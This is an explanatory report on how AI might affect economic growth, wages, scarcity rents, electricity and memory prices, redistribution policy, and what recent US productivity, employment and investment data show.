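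The survey answers, when fed into the model, imply a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Half of the respondents gave answers that imply gains between 3% and 19%. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for this calculation, and they may have followed AI more closely than the other respondents. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. The survey helps show what people are preparing for, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

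The model's most important omission is robots, which could take over the jobs whose wages rise by 34%. The model also assumes that displaced workers are fully skilled from their first day in a new occupation, so it understates individual losses. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticises it for ignoring whether people could afford the extra output. Some outside economists who read a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, while others thought the paper might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

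### When workers in bottleneck jobs gain

The electricians and nurses in the extreme scenario do well because their work has become the bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers in this position usually gain. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, because people still drive the lorries and stock the shelves. Farming once employed at least 80% of American workers and now employs fewer than 2%, yet income per worker is about 25 times higher than in the late eighteenth century. The essay concludes that if AI is going to outperform people at a task, workers should hope it does so by a wide margin.

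The two-task economy introduced at the start, with σ at 0.5, shows why the margin matters. Half the workers do each task until machines take over the first. The displaced workers may or may not be able to move to the second.

| Output of the automated task, compared with before | Wage in the other task if nobody can move in | Wage in the other task if everyone moves in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | unchanged |
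| 5 times | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |
| No limit | 4 times | 4 times |

If machines only double the output of their task, competition from displaced workers eliminates the whole wage gain. If machines make that output almost free, even doubling the number of workers in the bottleneck job barely reduces its pay. In the middle column, bottleneck workers earn their highest wages, but displaced workers earn nothing.

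Much of the 34% gain in the extreme scenario arises because many workers have not yet changed occupation. By 2030, cognitive jobs equal to about 13% of the workforce have disappeared and unemployment is eight points above normal, so most of the people who need to change occupation are still looking for work. By the paper's formulas, if everyone could change occupation freely, all workers would earn the same wage, about 7% above the no-AI path. If people could also build as much capital as they wanted at its normal return, that wage would be about 30% above the no-AI path. An electrician's long-run pay therefore depends less on the number of electricians than on how quickly tools and machines become plentiful.

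Wages can fall for nearly everyone if AI takes over many tasks but does them only slightly more cheaply than people. Employers then buy scarce machines to do work that people could have done at almost the same cost. If the supply of capital also grows only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental price, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9% lower than they would have been without AI.

The farming comparison is reassuring about the long run but offers little evidence about how one generation will fare. When threshing machines spread through England, they took away much of the winter work that farm labourers relied on to buy food, and in 1830 the labourers rioted and smashed the machines. Areas with more jobs outside farming had few or no riots. The labourers' descendants became much richer, but those gains came too late to help the labourers themselves.

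The other danger is that machines take over the bottleneck job next. Once they can do it, nobody earns more for it than a machine would cost, as in Restrepo's long-run result. Trammell and Korinek show that wages can also fall when investors move money from equipment for human workers into robots that work alone. In their example, investors do this when robots become more productive, which leaves each worker with fewer tools. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human part of the economy, doubling the robots' productivity lowers wages by 29% unless workers also become more productive.

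This makes retraining risky. Becoming an electrician usually takes four or five years, so someone who leaves an office job in 2027 may not qualify until 2032. By then, other office workers will have chosen the same trade, and robots may be able to pull cable.

### Who earns scarcity rents

A scarcity rent is income that the owner of a scarce input earns because its supply can't quickly expand. Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to make, factories can produce a million a year, and a million buyers are willing to pay $30,000 each. The price will be about $30,000, and the sellers will earn $20 billion a year above their costs. The rent disappears once factories can produce enough chips to bring the price down to cost.

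Anthropic's model can't include such rents because it has only one kind of capital, so a chip earns the same return as a warehouse. In practice, Nvidia, which designs AI chips, has earned far more than most owners of capital. Its accounts show that in the year to January 2025 it had $130 billion of sales and $98 billion left after production costs, of which it spent only $13 billion on research. TSMC, which manufactures the chips, kept 56% of its 2024 sales after production costs, compared with Nvidia's 75%. Part of Nvidia's profit is a return on the risk it took by investing early in AI.

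Rents on chips can vanish quickly. The memory maker SK Hynix made a large loss in 2023, when memory was plentiful, but by the third quarter of 2025 its operating profit was almost half of its sales. Investors who bore the loss would say the later profit was partly compensation for the risk.

Land is different because nobody can produce more of it in a good location. If a city caps housing permits, cheaper construction raises the value of each plot. About two thirds of American households own their homes, so this gain reaches far more people than Nvidia's profits do, but renters pay for it.

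A licence can also earn a rent, which doesn't always go to the person doing the work. New York limited the number of taxi medallions, the permits a cab needs to pick up passengers on the street, and by 2014 some sold for more than $1 million. Many drivers leased medallions by the shift, so much of the rent went to the owners. Then Uber and similar services brought in thousands of cars without medallions, and within a few years the price of a medallion fell below $200,000. Passengers gained, but drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion at the top of the market couldn't repay their debts.

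People who control the best AI might also earn a rent from it. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵), a Chinese account of a Harvard talk in September 2026, reports that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, described tests in which AI models negotiated with each other. Stronger models consistently got better terms from weaker ones, and the people involved didn't notice the imbalance. If the same happens in real markets, a family that can afford only a cheap model could pay a little more for everything its AI buys.

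Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect hardware to earn more than software in the long run, because companies can copy an AI model in moments but have to build every chip and robot. They assume that software and hardware are complements, so if machines could do all essential work, the income share of computers, robots and other physical capital would approach 100%. The share of AI software would rise at first and then shrink towards zero. A company with no serious rivals could still keep the price of its software high for a long time.

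Either way, few people would receive much of this income directly. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale from zero (perfect equality) to one (a single person has everything).

### What data centres do to other people's bills

Data centres can raise electricity prices for everyone else on the same grid. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion total, or about $140 for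 each person in the region, although businesses pay much of it.

The auction pays nearly every power station the same price, including those whose owners paid off the construction costs decades ago. For those owners, the price increase is almost pure scarcity rent. The increase should also encourage companies to build new power stations, but only if they can get turbines, permits and a grid connection.

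More demand doesn't always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. Both findings can be right, because the effect of new demand depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours lowers that figure to 8.3 cents if the existing lines and power stations can supply it. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new ones, the figure rises to 11.7 cents.

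Other customers' bills therefore depend on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new equipment. In 2025, Ohio's regulator made new data centres in one utility's territory pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for lines that a data centre asked for and then didn't need, but it doesn't stop the price of power itself from rising across the region.

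No local regulator sets the price of memory, which is much the same everywhere. AI chips need a special kind of memory, and manufacturers have shifted production towards it. In December 2025, Micron announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so it could supply larger customers, including AI companies. Memory prices then doubled or tripled in early 2026. For a $600 laptop that had contained $60 of memory, a tripling would add $120, or 20%, to the cost. More expensive devices can make digital goods cost more to use for a while, even as AI makes the software cheaper.

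### Making more or sharing the rent

A government can respond to a scarcity rent by helping people produce more of whatever is scarce, or by taxing the rent and sharing the money. Suppose annual rents in a city of 100,000 homes rise by $2,000 per home. If the government taxed the whole increase and divided the money equally, every household would get $2,000. That would fully compensate tenants like the care household, but the city would still have only 100,000 homes. If builders added enough homes to bring rents back down, tenants would save the same amount and more families could live there, though the building might take years.

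The better response depends on why the input is scarce. Taxing land values doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government can share the rent from land with little loss of production. Taxing the profits of memory-chip makers could delay the new factories that would end the shortage. Licences are awkward because the government can remove the scarcity it created, but people have spent money or years in training to get them.

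Making capital easier to build would do a great deal for workers in Anthropic's model. These are the results for the extreme scenario at different speeds of capital supply, with total pay calculated from GDP and the labour share:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Average wage, compared with no AI | Labour share | Total pay, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9% | 41% | −17% |
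| 3% (main case) | +10% | 45% | about the same |
| 6% | +18% | 47% | +7% |
| No limit | +30% | 49% | +17% |

Capital income rises by about 80% in every row. More of that income comes from scarcity when capital is slow to expand. When capital expands easily, owners earn a normal return on many more machines, which also make workers more productive. Faster permits for power stations and data centres could therefore raise wages as well as output, but they wouldn't restore labour's previous share of income or do much for an accountant who can't find another job.

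Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) combines both approaches. On the supply side, it proposes that the federal government pay states to recognise one another's occupational licences and shorten the route to qualification, while keeping the rules on what licensed workers may do. This would help displaced workers move into jobs that are still in demand, but it would also lower the premium that people already in those jobs earn. The reform would not allow AI to do licensed work, a change that could expand supply much more.

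To redistribute gains from AI, Anthropic proposes investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It wants to start them before unemployment rises because they need time to grow. Even so, $5,000 growing at 7% a year would be worth less than $10,000 after a decade, and Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't replace a lost income. For unemployment of around 10%, it proposes longer unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. For much higher unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income and national investment funds, but the company is less certain of the right answer.

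Growiec and colleagues compare the main ways of raising and sharing the money. They favour either giving everyone an unsellable stake in capital or taxing capital income and paying it out equally. If machines did all the work and capital earned all income, a 50% tax paid out equally would halve the spread of incomes. With shared ownership, payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas owners could lobby to keep a basic income from growing. But the comparison treats investment as fixed. A high tax in one country could drive capital abroad, leaving fewer machines for the workers who stayed.

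Other taxes have narrower uses. A tax on land is hard to avoid, but it couldn't replace most taxes on wages unless natural resources earned a much larger share of income. A consumption tax discourages investment less than a tax on capital does, but it takes a larger share of income from poorer people, who spend more of what they earn. A "token tax" on the use of AI models would raise less and less in Growiec and colleagues' framework, because they expect software to earn a shrinking share of income. McCrory supports one for a different reason. In the Harvard talk, he compared it to a tax on carbon or tobacco, which can succeed by discouraging use even if it raises little money.

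Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. They also note that governments mostly failed to compensate the American towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports.

Redistribution would be much harder if AI replaced many workers without raising productivity much. Korinek and colleagues describe a case that keeps the substantial scenario's technology but assumes more automation, no new tasks for people, and slow capital supply. In that case, GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Owners of capital would have little reason to agree to that, and a government relying on transfers alone would have little of the gain left for anyone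 else.

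## What economic data and forecasting studies show so far

Anthropic's scenarios put US GDP in 2030 between 1.6% and 32% above what it would be without AI. US statistics up to late 2026 don't show which scenario is closest to reality. Output per hour is growing somewhat faster than in the 2010s, companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, and white-collar employment has fallen, but AI's usefulness is only one possible cause of each.

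### The latest US figures

GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. An annualised rate is how much the economy would grow in a year at one quarter's pace, so GDP rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew at an annualised 4.9% in one quarter, its fastest pace since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It grew by 2.4% over the whole year. The Bureau first estimated the quarterly rate at 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure is a poor guide to the trend.

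Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell 0.1% over the past year, and total output has risen only 0.1% a year since 2019. Binder's industrial explosion would need machinery and metals to grow fastest, so there is no sign of one yet. However, Binder doesn't expect it to start until machines can do all the work.

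Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower this share, but it was already falling long before companies could use generative AI.

### Building AI and using it

GDP counts the construction of a data centre whether or not anybody finds the AI useful. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, statisticians add $10 billion of investment and subtract $6 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion even if the building stands idle. If an insurer's staff use AI to settle the same claims in fewer hours, the gain appears in productivity rather than GDP.

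Much of the recent US growth came from investment. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the first estimate for the quarter, business investment rose at a 12.7% annualised rate and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. Brown (2026) attributes the later upward revision to growth to AI construction, software and consumer spending in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

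Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres squeezed out home building, as we would expect if builders and electricians were a bottleneck. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. We can't separate the two explanations using these figures.

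Investment also raises labour productivity, because workers with more equipment usually produce more per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves this effect out, but it still rises when people and machines simply work harder. A warehouse that packs 10% more parcels in December because everyone hurries hasn't discovered a better way to pack. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore estimate how hard firms are running their staff and equipment, and subtract that too. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, uses their data to compare three periods:

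| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Part due to TFP, after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since the second period, but only 0.2 points of that came from total factor productivity. Most of the rest came from additional equipment and more intensive use of it.

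The most recent adjusted figures are weaker still. In the year to mid-2026, ordinary TFP rose by 1.1% but adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. The bank calculated this in August, before the BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter GDP growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. That revision would raise the adjusted figure by roughly 0.2 points, leaving it slightly below zero. The data also exclude the strong third quarter. Nobody can observe effort directly, so a small fall is better read as no clear growth than as a decline in technology.

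Li also looks for AI's effect by industry. Professional services, information, finance and education use AI most, but only professional services clearly contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic. This is mild evidence against a large effect so far. However, the adoption surveys count a firm that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around it.

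The headline productivity growth figures could also be too high. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* points out that the records used to correct official job counts leave out unauthorised immigrants. If statisticians miss a growing number of workers, they attribute those workers' output to the workers they do count. Missing an extra 1% of hours over two years would overstate productivity growth by half a percentage point a year.

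### Why a steep rise would look like this too

AI's total effect on productivity should still be small on almost any view, because people use it for so little of their work (about 1.4% in mid-2026, in Anthropic's model). If AI cut the cost of that work by as much as the model's "substantial" scenario assumes, it would have raised productivity by about 0.6% in total, or 0.2 percentage points a year over three years. Statisticians revise the data by more than that, so the effect would be too small to detect.

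The next few years would look very different if use kept growing rapidly. Suppose AI added 0.1 points to growth in 2024, and compare a contribution that doubles every year with one that soon levels off:

| Year | Contribution to growth if it keeps doubling | Contribution if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2026 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2027 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
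| 2028 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 2029 | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2030 | 6.4 points | 0.5 points |

Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. The two paths would be hard to tell apart until 2028 but clearly different by 2029. Weak data now are therefore little evidence against a steep rise. They aren't evidence for one either, since technologies that turn out to be minor also start with small effects.

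The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance that the US is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. The bank's researchers found a similar split when they used only data up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way, with labour productivity again giving the more optimistic signal.

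The comparison is encouraging, but it relies on an episode that we know ended well. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier lull, from the 1970s to the 1990s, when heavy spending on computers brought little visible gain. Anyone using the same reasoning in 1975 would have waited about twenty years for the gains to appear. Even a full repeat of the 1990s boom would mean labour productivity growth of about 3.3% a year, far below explosive growth.

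### Missing white-collar jobs

Employment might show AI's effects before productivity does. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. By the report's definition, the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people, rather than layoffs.

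The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, too early for AI to have replaced many office workers. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. If other factors would have slowed white-collar employment growth by half a percentage point a year after 2019, the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs would fall by about 1.1 million.

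Job advertisements are somewhat better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI heavily, but almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. Interest rates affect every industry, so they can't easily explain this difference by themselves. They might still explain part of it, because some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, hired too many juniors in 2021.

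Even if AI now did the work of all 1.5 million people, it would be doing slightly less than 1% of American jobs. The jobs figures are compatible with the small productivity effect calculated above, and are little evidence of whether growth will later explode. Total job growth is weak too. Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, according to Mutikani (2026) in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. We would expect slow hiring and rising output from automation, but also from a shrinking supply of workers.

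### What companies' spending implies

Investment plans are evidence about the future, or at least about what companies expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work out how large a productivity gain would justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Combined capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
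| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion |

They assume that a quarter of this equipment wears out each year and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out. Their capital stock was then 155/0.25, or $620 billion. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor m, the companies want m times as much capital. Between 2024 and 2027 they have to replace a year's wear on the old stock, build the extra stock, and replace three years' wear on the larger one:

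620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m] = 2,452.

The right-hand side is total spending over the four years, in billions of dollars, and the solution is m = 2.7. The 2027 figure is uncertain because none of the five companies has given formal guidance for that year, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would be 2.4.

The AI sector was about 3% of the economy before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. That is far more than the gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over ten years that Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, but still much less than explosive growth.

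The calculation reflects what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who didn't come. At the peak of that boom, telecoms investment was about 1.5% of GDP. The five companies' forecast spending for 2026 equals 2.4% of GDP, though that includes what they spend abroad. Managers could also be right about the technology and still overspend, because each company may be building for a market that only one or two of them can win.

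Wachter and Wachter get larger numbers by adding a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold boom in 2029 and again in 2030. The extra GDP is 5% with no further booms. With two, it is 58% in the abstract but about 40% in the introduction. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the investment data support only the first boom.

The top scenario also leaves out bottlenecks, because the model adds the AI sector's output to the rest of the economy's, which treats the two as perfect substitutes. Suppose AI is 8% of the economy after the first boom, as in the paper's lowest scenario, and two more booms multiply its output by 7.2. Adding the outputs raises GDP by a further 50%. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between AI and everything else, the same expansion raises GDP by only about 7%. This objection applies less to the first boom, because companies presumably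 accounted for falling prices when they decided how much to build.

### Economists, insiders and superforecasters

AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth in Tom Cunningham's compendium of growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035, as Moll and Imas note. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could raise growth to 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says it could reach 30% or more. Elon Musk, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, expects the economy to double in five or six years, or 12 to 15% growth a year. Acemoglu's estimate, by contrast, is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

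Some of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu assumed that firms would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in ten years, whereas Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter value that country at $52 trillion a year, well over today's US GDP, by treating it as 300 million extra workers who each add $175,000, as an average cognitive worker does.

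But that price holds only if the last of the 300 million would be worth as much as an analyst is today. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ = 0.3, implies that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19% to 48%. People with the same expectations about the geniuses could therefore have GDP estimates that differ several-fold.

Debate alone doesn't seem to close the gap between forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts, including AI specialists, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months. One question was the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%.

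The institute later asked 22 people to spend 20 to 80 hours each on a related dispute over whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, so neither could point to an early event that would prove the other wrong.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, which is weak evidence that they can forecast the rest of the century. They also forecast AI progress poorly. In the 2022 tournament, they gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to trust the experts more about capabilities, but it doesn't show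 who is better at judging how capabilities turn into economic growth.

### The bet, and what to watch before it ends

Moll has bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Growth last reached 15% during the Second World War, when factories ran at full capacity and hired workers left unemployed by the Depression.

The bet tests only the most extreme forecasts, so a win for Moll would leave most of the dispute open, though a loss would be decisive. If growth averaged 12% from 2027 to 2033, Americans would be more than twice as rich and Moll would still win. Moll would also win in most cases if growth fell within Amodei's range of 10 to 15%. A growth explosion that began in 2035 wouldn't count.

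How much work people do with AI should separate the forecasts sooner. If the share grows at a steady rate from 1.4% in mid-2026 to the level that each of Anthropic's scenarios assumes for 2030, it passes through these values:

| Scenario | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Substantial | 2.6% | 4.8% | 12% |
| Extreme | 3.4% | 8.1% | 30% |

Good surveys could distinguish the modest path from the extreme one by 2028, about when GDP on the two paths would begin to differ noticeably. Usage figures are most useful for testing Moll and Imas's claim that adoption will be slow.

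Company accounts should show soon after the investment whether it was a mistake. Wachter and Wachter assume a 15% return and 25% annual depreciation. On those assumptions, the five companies' larger capital stock has to earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation, up from about $250 billion for their 2022 stock. If customers won't pay that much by 2028, the companies will probably cut investment, and the construction boom will become a drag on GDP.

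Neither measure can distinguish an economy heading for explosive growth from one getting a one-time gain from cheap office work. Spread over 15 years, Jones and Tonetti's 19 to 48% gain would add between 1.2 and 2.6 points a year to growth, enough to look like a second computer boom. Productivity in factories and on building sites is more revealing because, on the weak-link view, its growth should stay slow for longer. If output per hour in manufacturing, now flat, began growing 5 or 10% a year, and construction followed, robots would be starting to remove the bottleneck that matters most to whether growth can keep accelerating.
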